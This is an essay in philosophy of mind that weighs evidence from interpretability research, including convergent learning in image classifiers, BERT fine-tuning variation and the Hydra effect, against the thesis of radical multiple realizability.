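# The universality hypothesis in interpretability as evidence against radical multiple realizability

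## Multiple realizability and the universality hypothesis

Two artificial neural networks can share a design, learn from the same examples and reach the same score after starting from different random numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the inner workings of trained networks, use experiments to investigate whether such networks also perform the task in the same way internally. Many of them expect separately trained networks to develop similar internal parts, an expectation called the universality hypothesis. By contrast, multiple realizability, an older thesis in the philosophy of mind, holds that many distinct lower-level kinds can realize one functional or mental kind, much as a spring trap and a glue trap both catch mice. Some philosophers hold a strong version of it, on which the way one system performs a function is a poor guide to how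 another does. If separately trained networks do converge, their convergence looks like evidence against the strong version.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that differ only in their random starting point learn largely the same features, or radically different ones that happen to perform equally well. They trained four networks with the same design, adapted from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On photographs held back from training, the networks' first guesses were right between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the time.

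Two networks can each classify 59 photographs in 100 correctly without getting the same 59 right, so networks with equal scores may still behave differently. The four networks certainly share the function of classifying these photographs with a given accuracy, but their functions may differ if we define them by the answer given for each photograph.

### What is inside a network

A network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. For each input a unit produces a number, its activation. In the commonest designs the unit multiplies each activation it receives from the layer below by a fixed number, a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero:

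a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the activations of the lower units, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. A lower unit's activity excites the higher unit if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every picture.

Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the network's error on successive batches of examples. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in this procedure, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training with a new seed produces a network in which almost every weight is different.

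Those differences in weights are weak evidence of multiple realizability. Li and colleagues point out that swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The first layer of their networks has 96 units, which can be ordered in about 10^150 ways, and these orderings are not different ways of classifying photographs. A useful comparison therefore needs a coarser description than the list of weights. Interpretability researchers mostly describe networks in terms of features and circuits.

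A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a wheel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identify features with directions in a layer's activations, meaning weighted combinations of units. A single unit is sometimes enough to represent a feature, but often it is not. In InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied most closely, one unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the associated behaviour. Otherwise, a researcher may have found only a correlate.

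A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The circuit consists of this car unit, the window and wheel features, and the weights between them. Philosophers would call such a circuit a candidate realizer, where a realizer is the lower-level mechanism that performs a given function (here, detecting cars) in a given system.

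### Putnam's argument and Fodor's

Hilary Putnam first published the case for multiple realizability in 1967, in a paper that Putnam (1975) reprinted as *The nature of mental states*. He argued against the view that pain is a brain state in the way that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. According to Putnam, a defender of this view has to find a physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature is in pain. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must all be capable of that state, and no creature incapable of pain may be capable of it. The view covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. A defender could still count "state A or state B" as a single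 physical state, but Putnam replied that this move "does not have to be taken seriously."

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* the argument takes a form close to this:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

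The argument is valid and its second premise is hard to dispute, so its success depends almost entirely on the first. Putnam offered that premise as an empirical conjecture and acknowledged what might count against it. He noted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet are almost identical in structure. He conceded that parallel evolution might also always lead to the same physical correlate of pain, though he called this an ambitious hypothesis. The universality hypothesis is a similar conjecture, about training rather than evolution.

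Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its place in a table that gives the probabilities of the next state and the resulting behaviour for every combination of internal state and sensory input. He argued that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Neural networks do not fit this two-level picture well, because two training runs can use identical chips but may still differ in their circuits, which lie between behaviour and hardware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam later held that even systems in different computational states can share a mental state. Comparing circuits bears more directly on that later claim than on the contrast between mammals and octopuses.

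Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned Putnam's point about minds into a point about the sciences in general. He took a special science to be any science other than basic physics, and he asked what it would take to reduce one of its laws to a law of physics. Write the law as S₁x → S₂x, roughly "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations". A reduction in the classical sense requires three further laws:

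- S₁x ⇄ P₁x
- S₂x ⇄ P₂x
- P₁x → P₂x

The last is an ordinary law of physics. The other two are bridge laws, which pair each kind in the special science with a kind in physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, the rule that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would have to be "wildly disjunctive": x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or P₃, and so on, where the items listed have nothing physical in common. The list would also have to include every possible form of money, since a law must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

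Fodor argued that a long disjunction matters even if it is true, because laws connect natural kinds, and joining two laws with "or" does not produce a third. It is a law that sunlight falling on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that sunlight falling on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Economics can therefore fail to reduce to physics even though every economic event is a physical event. Fodor accepted the weaker doctrine that every event is physical, which he called token physicalism. He expected psychology to be related to neurology as economics is to physics, but he did not claim to have a conclusive proof and treated the question as empirical.

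Many philosophers and psychologists took multiple realizability to show that higher-level explanations are autonomous, meaning independent of facts about their realizers. In the strongest versions of this view described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive science neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance. The same conclusion would apply to neural networks if every seed produced its own circuit for detecting cars. "Detects cars" would then correspond to "contains circuit 1 or circuit 2 or circuit 3", with a new entry for each training run, and a researcher who had studied one network's circuit would know little about the next. But if ten thousand seeds produced only two circuits, the disjunction would be short enough to write down and study.

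### Three strengths of the thesis

Multiple realizability comes in three strengths, depending on where the different realizers are. They may be in different kinds of system, such as a human, an octopus and a computer; in different individuals of one kind, such as two people who do the same sum using different neural mechanisms; or in one system at different times, as when a patient recovers speech after a stroke and other tissue has taken over the work. Radical multiple realizability is the claim that different realizers occur among individuals of one kind, or within one individual over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "radical" more narrowly, only for differences within a single system over time, the form that Ned Block and Terence Horgan emphasized. Fodor had already allowed for both forms when he supposed that different neurological structures might serve the same psychological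 function "across times or across organisms".

The radical claim matters because reductionists can easily answer the claim that mental states are realized differently in different species. David Lewis argued in 1969 that pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be both 03 and 61 without contradiction if one won this week and the other last week. Jaegwon Kim developed this reply into a theory of local reductions, one for each type of physical structure, and admitted that the types would probably be narrower than species. If, as radical multiple realizability holds, individuals of one species differ from one another and each differs from its own past, then a local reduction covers only one individual at one time and has little of the generality that people want from a science.

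Comparing networks trained from different random seeds tests the claim about individuals of one kind. The conditions are better than in biology, because the networks have the same design, training examples and objective, whereas even identical twins have different histories. This comparison does not test the claim about different kinds of system, which requires comparing networks of different designs, or networks with brains. It also does not test the claim about one system over time, which requires following a single network through training, or damaging it and seeing what takes over.

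Taken literally, the radical thesis is only that different realizers of the same function exist, so one well-studied pair of networks with unlike circuits for the same function would prove it, and no number of matching pairs could refute it. Matching pairs can still undermine the conclusion about autonomy, which requires unlike realizers to be common. We therefore need evidence about how often, and in which respects, networks with different seeds diverge.

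### The universality hypothesis

Li and colleagues used the term "convergent learning" for cases where several networks learn features that match one to one, or where small groups of features jointly represent the same information. To look for it, they ran two of their networks on the ImageNet validation photographs and recorded how strongly every unit responded. They then correlated each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of the other, and paired units that responded alike. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17 percent in the first layer, 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth.

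On those figures, most units in the middle of the network look idiosyncratic, but a unit can lack a match even when both networks represent the same feature. For example, one network might spread its response to human faces over six units and the other over five, which would leave one unit unmatched. The authors therefore tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of several units in the other. In the first two layers this worked well with only a few units, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor, and the authors could not say whether the networks really differed there or the method had failed. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

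Five years later Olah and colleagues made a bolder claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This claim covers circuits as well as features, and it applies to networks with different designs and training data, not just different seeds. Their evidence was a couple of simple visual features, including curve detectors, that they had seen in several well-known image classifiers. They acknowledged that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal." They also did not think that earlier work on correlated units had settled the matter, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs but are different features. They wrote that a proper demonstration would first establish what several features are, then find the same features in many models, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects them in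 each.

"Zoom In" deliberately overstates its claims. It recalls Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 made three claims about cells, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong. It also uses cells to show why universality matters. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on cells in general and study those of a few important species. They could still use the word "cell", but they would have very little to say about what cells in general are made of. Similarly, if universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers can hope to compile something like a periodic table of visual features; if it is mostly false, they will have to study a handful of important models one at a time. The second case corresponds to Fodor's disjunction, in which a single higher-level kind is realized by many different physical kinds.

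Many positions lie between those extremes, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) draws a distinction that helps to sort them. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that such networks share a family of solutions, but that different training runs produce different members of it. Barez and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. They call universality weak if networks share algorithms but encode them differently, and strong if their internal representations converge. They find the weak form better supported, and they note that recent studies have found the similarity scores usually cited for the strong form to be fragile.

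If strong universality held without exception, networks that differ only in their random seed would provide no examples of radical multiple realizability. Weak universality, on which networks learn different solutions from a common family, is harder to interpret. A defender of multiple realizability can point to the differences between the solutions, and a critic can reply that they all belong to one family.

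There are three positions on the evidence. The first is that convergence counts against radical multiple realizability, because separately trained networks would not keep arriving at the same features and circuits if systems of one type commonly had different realizers. The second is that networks often perform the same function by different mechanisms, so the recurring features are a limited exception and the radical thesis stands. The third is that the answer depends on grain, meaning how finely one describes the function and the mechanism, so the same two networks can count as alike under one description and different under another.

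## The case that convergence counts against radical multiple realizability

Philosophers argued from convergence against radical multiple realizability before anyone compared circuits across artificial networks. Their evidence was the success of neuroscience. Neuroscientists study vision in macaques partly to learn about vision in humans, which would make little sense if the two species processed images by unrelated mechanisms. Jaegwon Kim suggested an argument of this kind in 1992, and John Bickle developed it in 1998. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can put it like this:

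1. If mental kinds had radically different realizers across existing species, or across individuals of one species, then methods that assume continuity between brains would produce few results.
2. Those methods produce many results.
3. So mental kinds do not have such different realizers.

Besides animal experiments, the methods include brain scans, which show common areas of high activity in people doing the same task, at a resolution finer than a millimetre. Kim and Bickle's argument also covers recovery from brain damage, the usual example of one system changing its realizers over time. Recovery follows a regular course, through mechanisms that other species share, and it usually leaves people performing worse than before the damage, so it is debatable whether the new tissue performs the same function as the old.

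Kim (1992) made a narrower claim than Bickle, about members of a single species. He wrote in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that neurophysiologists share a "probably well grounded" belief that members of one species do not differ hugely in how they realize mental states, and he called it a fortunate fact that humans are so alike. He did not dispute that different species realize mental states differently. Kim's claim is the relevant one here because radical multiple realizability concerns individuals of one kind.

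Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, supported the argument with the history of brain mapping. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by comparing species and partly by asking what each area does. Korbinian Brodmann's map of the brain, from the early twentieth century, drew on several species, as did David Ferrier's earlier experiments with electrical stimulation. In vision research, such maps then helped scientists work out which steps the processing of an image involves. Bechtel and Mundale concluded that this work assumes a common realization of visual mechanisms across species. (They also accused their opponents of describing minds coarsely and brains finely, a charge that belongs to the debate about grain.)

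In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) reject a premise they attribute to Bechtel and Mundale, that neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology if mental states were multiply realized. They compare the psychologist to someone who watches chess without knowing the rules. People can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand. Someone watching a game with carved pieces might notice that the front-row pieces have the same size and shape, and guess correctly that they all move alike. The physical details of one set thus help reveal the rules, even though a coconut set may lack them.

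McGrath and Russin are right that we can learn about a function by studying one of its many realizers. But Kim and Bickle's inference is from one brain to another. An observer may learn the rules of chess from a carved set without getting any idea of what the coconut set looks like. A success in neuroscience or interpretability counts against radical multiple realizability only if researchers correctly predicted what one realizer is like from studying another.

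### Ancestry and constraint

Even correct predictions from macaques to humans may be weak evidence against multiple realizability, because inheritance from a common ancestor would make the two species' visual systems alike even if many other mechanisms could do the same job. Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, therefore argues that Bechtel and Mundale chose the wrong sort of evidence. Kim holds that the relevant evidence comes from homoplasious traits, which resemble each other without common inheritance, and that homologous traits, which species inherit from a shared ancestor, do not bear on the question.

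Convergent evolution provides traits of the second sort. In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) used it to defend the mental constraint thesis, which holds that there are few ways to build a humanlike mind. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) report that Shapiro expected a "handful" of realizers for a given mental state, where the standard view allows hundreds or thousands. They compare this with drilling for oil, where a bit has to cut rock quickly without wearing out and only two types are practical. Unrelated lineages often evolve similar structures, which would be rare if functions constrained their realizers very little. Octopus and vertebrate eyes, which Putnam had already mentioned, share features of the lens and similar proportions, many of which prevent a blurring called spherical aberration.

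Mallatt and Feinberg extend the case to consciousness, which on their criteria evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. All three groups have image-forming eyes, large brain regions for memory, and brains divided into modules, an arrangement that reduces the wiring needed in computer simulations. Some of this agreement is weak evidence, because Mallatt and Feinberg count an animal as conscious only if its neural pathways map the world in an orderly layout and it can learn elaborate behaviour from rewards and punishments, so every group that qualified was bound to have orderly maps and good memory. The areas that do similar jobs also lie in different places in the three kinds of brain. Mallatt and Feinberg conclude that the evidence refutes nearly unlimited variety, but they still accept some of the classic examples of multiple realizability.

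Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's functions restrict what can realize them because a brain does many connected things at once, whereas the familiar examples of multiple realizability have clean, single purposes. In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon replaces neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Cao points out that real neurons exchange more than electrical pulses. Nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through tissue, affects them, as does ATP, a molecule that cells also use as fuel. Cells called astrocytes help to regulate the connections between neurons. A replacement would have to reproduce all of this at the right speed, since the role of many mental states depends on how fast they respond. Each further requirement rules out more materials. In Cao's example, colour is not one of the brain's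 functional properties, yet plausibly no collection of green-looking materials could duplicate everything a brain does.

Cao limits this argument to the whole mental life of an organism. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about multiple realization for very specific capacities in restricted conditions, because fewer properties matter there. Cao cites neural networks as relatively successful examples. Adding numbers and labelling photographs are specific capacities, so the argument gives us little reason to expect every network to do them in the same way. It suggests at most that agreement between networks should increase as tasks become more demanding, which is close to contravariance, the claim that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. We have to compare networks to find out whether they converge on the tasks that interpretability researchers have studied most closely.

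### The same argument about networks

Interpretability researchers examine a few models closely and hope that what they find holds for others. Kim and Bickle's argument therefore carries over with little change:

1. If separately trained networks commonly performed the same function by unlike circuits, then a circuit found in one network would be a poor guide to the circuits in others.
2. A circuit found in one network is often a good guide to the circuits in others.
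3. So separately trained networks do not commonly perform the same function by unlike circuits.

Some researchers accept something close to the opening conditional. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), if small networks trained on one task can learn totally different circuits, the search for principles that generalize "may be doomed". A large language model might then contain many separate circuits for the same task, which would make even a single model hard to understand. Based on its own experiments, the paper takes a more hopeful view of universality.

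The claim that findings carry over from one network to another is harder to establish. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested it on a simple kind of attention head, one that attends to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from some positions in a text to others. Trott looked for these heads in 36 networks from the Pythia family, nine random seeds in each of four sizes. In all four sizes they tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. A curve that used only the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly each network's best head attended to the preceding token. The heads' positions within the network varied considerably more. Trott measured where the heads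 direct their attention, which does not establish that they play the same part in each network's computation.

Success on one type of head gives little support to a general premise. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers have confirmed universality only in toy models and for specific tasks, and that findings about toy models may not apply to large ones. The premise about networks is much less secure than the corresponding premise about neuroscience, which rests on more than a century of results.

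However, shared ancestry is less of a problem for evidence from networks than for evidence from macaques. Two networks with different seeds start from unrelated weights, so neither can inherit a circuit from the other or from a common source. They do share a design and training data, but this is what makes them the same type of system, and the radical thesis is about systems of the same type. Ancestry is a problem only when one model is a further-trained copy of another, as many released models are. We can learn almost nothing about how freely realizers vary from agreement between a model and its copy.

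### How much a match is worth

As a deduction, the argument requires a good deal of confidence in its premises. Shapiro's method was more modest. According to Sirgiovanni's (2007) review of *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro treated multiple realizability and the mental constraint thesis as rival empirical hypotheses and compared their likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

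For networks, let F be the hypothesis that training leads to few circuits for a given task, and V the hypothesis that circuits vary freely. Suppose we know the circuit in one network and then find the same circuit in a second. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(match | F) / P(match | V)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are two possible circuits if F is true and a hundred if V is true, all equally probable in each case. The chance of a match is 1/2 on F and 1/100 on V, so a match favours F by 50 to 1. After a match, someone who had thought V ten times as probable as F should think F five times as probable as V. A mismatch has a probability of 1/2 on F and 99/100 on V, so it favours V by only about two to one, and it would take six mismatches to outweigh one match.

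The match is strong evidence only because it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring if circuits varied freely. Now suppose the test is crude and 40 percent of unlike pairs pass it. The chance of an apparent match becomes 70 percent on F and about 41 percent on V, so the evidence favours F by less than two to one. Correlated activity is a crude test in this sense, as the example of the fur and dog detectors showed. The argument therefore depends heavily on how precisely researchers can tell one circuit from another.

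Training may also be more likely to produce some circuits than others. If a hundred circuits could perform a task but training produces one of them 90 percent of the time, two networks will match in about 81 percent of cases. Frequent matches are therefore good evidence that one realizer predominates, but they don't show how many others could exist.

### Actual and possible variety

The argument from convergence is about the realizers that existing systems have. Many philosophers reserve the term "multiple realization" for actual cases and use "multiple realizability" to include possible ones, a usage that Figdor (2010) describes and adopts. Some think that no experiment could bear on the possible cases. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, quote Richard Fumerton's remark that watching enough *Star Trek* is sufficient to settle the matter, but they disagree because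 they think the choice between theories of mind depends on evidence. The argument from convergence doesn't require resolving this dispute. If an engineer built a circuit that training never produces by setting a network's weights by hand, it would prove that a different realizer is possible, but it would not change how often trained networks develop similar circuits.

*Multiple Realizability, Constraints, and Identity* (2013) raises a related objection, arguing that the mental constraint thesis does not conflict with the kind of multiple realizability that matters for reduction or autonomy. The objection has some force if "few realizers" means two or three, since two are enough for Putnam's argument that a mental kind is not identical to any one physical kind. But the radical thesis is also supposed to show that one individual's realizer is a poor guide to another's, and a short list of common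 realizers would undermine that claim.

Defenders of multiple realizability can also reply that researchers generalize in the cases where it works. Scientists choose animals that resemble humans in the relevant respect, and they have little reason to publicize unsuccessful comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Figdor points to frequent anomalies in brain scanning, where different people, or the same person at different times, use different brain areas for the same task. In interpretability, Trott chose to study attention heads that attend to the preceding token partly because they are simple and useful, and so likely to appear in many models.

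This reply can be serious. If, to use invented numbers, each of a hundred features independently had a 1 percent chance of matching across two networks, a researcher who checked them all would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one match, and publishing that match alone would tell readers very little.

The critic of radical multiple realizability can answer that selection bias explains why reported successes outnumber reported failures, but does not cause features to match. If 50 of the 100 features matched, that would count strongly against free variation, which predicts about one match. Researchers can also remove much of the bias by choosing their features in advance and reporting every comparison. Trott partly did this by applying one definition to all 36 networks and reporting the weak agreement about position along with the strong agreement about timing.

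The choice of examples can favour either side. In a comment on Polger and Shapiro's article, Kenneth Aizawa complained that they had judged neural plasticity by an unpromising case, an experiment in which scientists redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the auditory part of the brain. He thought they should have considered the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads, which has to keep working as the head grows. Polger and Shapiro replied that they had discussed several kinds of plasticity.

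A fair test would use a sample of features that neither side had chosen because they looked promising. Li and colleagues came close to this by comparing networks unit by unit. Most units in the first layer had a good match, but most in the fourth did not.

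## The case that one function is realized in many ways

Local reductions would identify human pain with one kind of brain state, canine pain with another, and so on. Ned Block objected in 1978 that this leaves out what makes all of these states pain. In *What Is Functionalism?*, first published in 1980, Block (2007) allows that each type of organism may have a single physical state that realizes pain, but he asks what all pains have in common. The functionalist answer is that they share a causal role. For instance, tissue damage tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it.

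In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block describes a machine that sells Coke for a dime and has two internal states. In S₁, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel only moves the machine to S₂. In S₂, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S₁. Gears, relays or microchips could all do this. Block challenges readers to think of a physical property that all possible machines in S₂ share and nothing else has. He grants that a difference in materials proves little, since wood and metal are at the same temperature when their molecules have the same average kinetic energy. But it is hard to think of a comparable property for S₂. Someone with a separate theory for each type of machine could predict what every one of them does with a nickel, but could not state the rule they all follow.

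Endicott (1993), in *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies*, sympathizes with this objection but thinks it hard to establish. Reductionists might accept the loss of some general laws in exchange for a simpler theory. They may also lose little, because humans and dogs respond to pain so differently that perhaps no interesting law covers both.

Endicott's own argument starts from differences within our species. Some adults represent language in both hemispheres, children do so until about the age of five, and brain damage can shift a function to a new area in a single person. The philosopher David Armstrong had proposed dividing human pain into subtypes if it turned out to have several realizers, though he found it "truly bizarre" to suppose that its physiology changes from person to person. Endicott continued the subdivision from human pain to Sally's pain, and then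 to Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on April 27, 1991. That pain cannot have two realizers because it happens only once, but this also makes it a single event rather than a kind. The reductionist can then claim only that each mental event is a physical event, which is the token physicalism that Fodor already accepted.

The subdivision goes that far only if realizers keep differing at every step. If people fell into two groups, one with language in the left hemisphere and one with it in both, the reductionist could stop at two kinds, each covering many people. Endicott's examples also mostly concern where in the brain a function is located, and tissue in a new place may work the same way as tissue in the old one.

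Terence Horgan took the idea further in 1993. "Multiple realizability might well begin at home," he wrote, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He suggested that, for all anyone knew, a belief might have radically different neural realizers in one person, even with the structure of that person's nervous system fixed at a single moment. This version doesn't require damage or relearning. Horgan emphasized that he was describing a gap in our knowledge, so the passage is not evidence that such variety exists. Such variety is very hard to look for in a living brain, but researchers can look for it in a neural network by holding the weights fixed and interfering with the network's parts one at a time.

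### Different eyes, the same computation

Weiskopf argues in *The functional unity of special science kinds* that similarity of function can be evidence for multiple realizability, whereas the argument from convergence treats similarity between separately formed systems as evidence against it. His main example is lateral inhibition, in which each active light receptor in an eye dampens the signals of its neighbours.

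Suppose a row of receptors receives light of strength 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 30, and each receptor's output is its own light minus a tenth of the combined light on its two neighbours. Leaving out the two ends, the outputs are 8, 7, 16, 25, 24. The output dips just before the light starts to increase and peaks just after the increase ends. This exaggerates the boundary, which helps an animal pick out edges. On the standard account, it also explains Mach bands, the illusory dark and light stripes that people see at the two ends of a gradient.

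Weiskopf describes how differently the eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals produce lateral inhibition. Each of the crab's lateral eyes has about 1,000 units, whose nerve fibres branch into a nearly random tangle and inhibit one another using histamine. The mammalian retina has orderly layers, and the inhibition begins in specialized horizontal cells, which have precise connections and use GABA instead. The crab's cells also inhibit themselves, unlike horizontal cells. Engineers have built silicon retinas that perform lateral inhibition without chemical messengers, so a drug that blocks those messengers would not affect them. Even within one person, the neurons that perform lateral inhibition for touch differ from those that perform it for sight.

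Lateral inhibition may not explain Mach bands. In the calculation above, an abrupt step in the light would also produce a dip and a peak, yet people do not seem to see the bands at abrupt steps. Weiskopf acknowledges this problem but replies that, whatever explains the bands, lateral inhibition is still a function that both eyes perform by different means.

Shapiro had used the same example to argue that there are few ways to build a visual system. Weiskopf answers that the constraint applies to the computation, not to the cells that carry it out. Both could be right if there are few good ways to process an image but many ways to build each one. But crabs and mammals are different kinds of animal, so the comparison supports ordinary multiple realizability more than the radical thesis. The contrast between touch and sight comes closer to supporting the radical thesis because it holds within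 one individual.

Weiskopf's argument limits what we can infer when two neural networks share a feature. If both contain a curve detector, they have a part with the same function, but a defender of multiple realizability can accept this and still expect the connections behind the two detectors to differ. The case for convergence therefore requires researchers to compare the weights as well as the features, as Olah and colleagues demand.

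### A hundred copies of BERT

Defenders of the radical thesis need systems of one type that do the same thing in different ways. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) seem to provide an example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it further to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

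On 9,815 new examples of the same sort, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on at most about 73 percent.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. This works for many ordinary examples, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the copies' scores on the standard test and on five types of pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50 percent on these five types.

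| Test | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Nearly all the copies failed on passives, and their scores were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. Because the copies all started from the same BERT, these similarities are only weak evidence of convergence, and their differences are more striking. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained separately from scratch would differ even more.

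The differences appear to be internal as well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 copies, one that made some use of syntax and one that treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The paper also reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) recovered nearly the same two groups from the networks' weights. Gradually changing one copy's weights into another's avoids high error within a group but meets a barrier of high error between groups.

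As with Li and colleagues' image classifiers, the copies have different functions if every answer counts, including those about the doctor and the lawyer. A defender of multiple realizability can reply that the copies share the function they were trained for, which is labelling ordinary sentence pairs. Similarly, spring traps and glue traps both count as mousetraps even if only one works on a wet floor.

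The reply is reasonable, but it makes the shared function less useful. Weiskopf holds that a property is a scientific kind only if many other regularities go with it. A copy of BERT's score of 84 percent on ordinary sentences is almost no help in predicting whether it can handle a swapped subject and object. The study is therefore better evidence that networks with equal scores can have different functions than it is evidence that one function has many realizers.

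That conclusion does little to help critics of the radical thesis, because however we count the functions, a researcher who had studied a copy that uses syntax would be wrong about the way many of the others work. A cleaner test would need two networks that give the same answer to every possible input. Researchers can check this for modular addition because it has a finite number of inputs. The best-known candidates are its Clock and Pizza solutions.

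### What happens when a layer stops working

Comparing copies of BERT cannot tell us whether realizers vary within a single network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, came closer to that question by disabling parts of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers has an attention part, consisting of attention heads, and a part called an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. Both add their outputs to a running total:

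zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here zₗ is the total after layer l, aₗ is the attention output and mₗ is the MLP output. The final total determines a score for every possible next token.

The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, then disabled the layer by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer had been adding directly. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also depend on the disabled layer's output.

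Later layers compensated for the disabled part in two ways. In one example, when the researchers disabled the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Some MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a part that had added 10 points to the score would lower the score by only about 3.

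The change in the MLPs gives little support to the claim, made by some writers on AI, that this result shows neural computations to be multiply realizable. An MLP that suppresses an answer less is not a second way of recalling which sport Wagner played. This matters because the MLPs account for much of the compensation. The size of the compensation followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, with 92 percent of the variance explained, and almost all of the compensation there came from the MLPs.

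The attention layer that contributes more is a better candidate for a new realizer. But McGrath and colleagues examined whole layers and could not tell whether the later layer replaced the missing information or only raised the score. They also did not settle whether to attribute the answer to the original layer or its backup.

The weights stayed the same throughout, so the backup was already in place before the damage, and the network did not have to relearn a lost skill, as a brain may do after a stroke. We can treat the whole arrangement as one mechanism with a spare part, or we can treat the layers that perform the function on each occasion as two different realizers. On the second view, the network would be an example of what Horgan imagined, a single structure that has more than one way of producing the same state at a single moment. It would be a weak example, though, because the backup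 takes over only when an experimenter disables something, which does not happen in ordinary use. Other researchers had already found backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an earlier language model, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that it may itself be an instance of universality.

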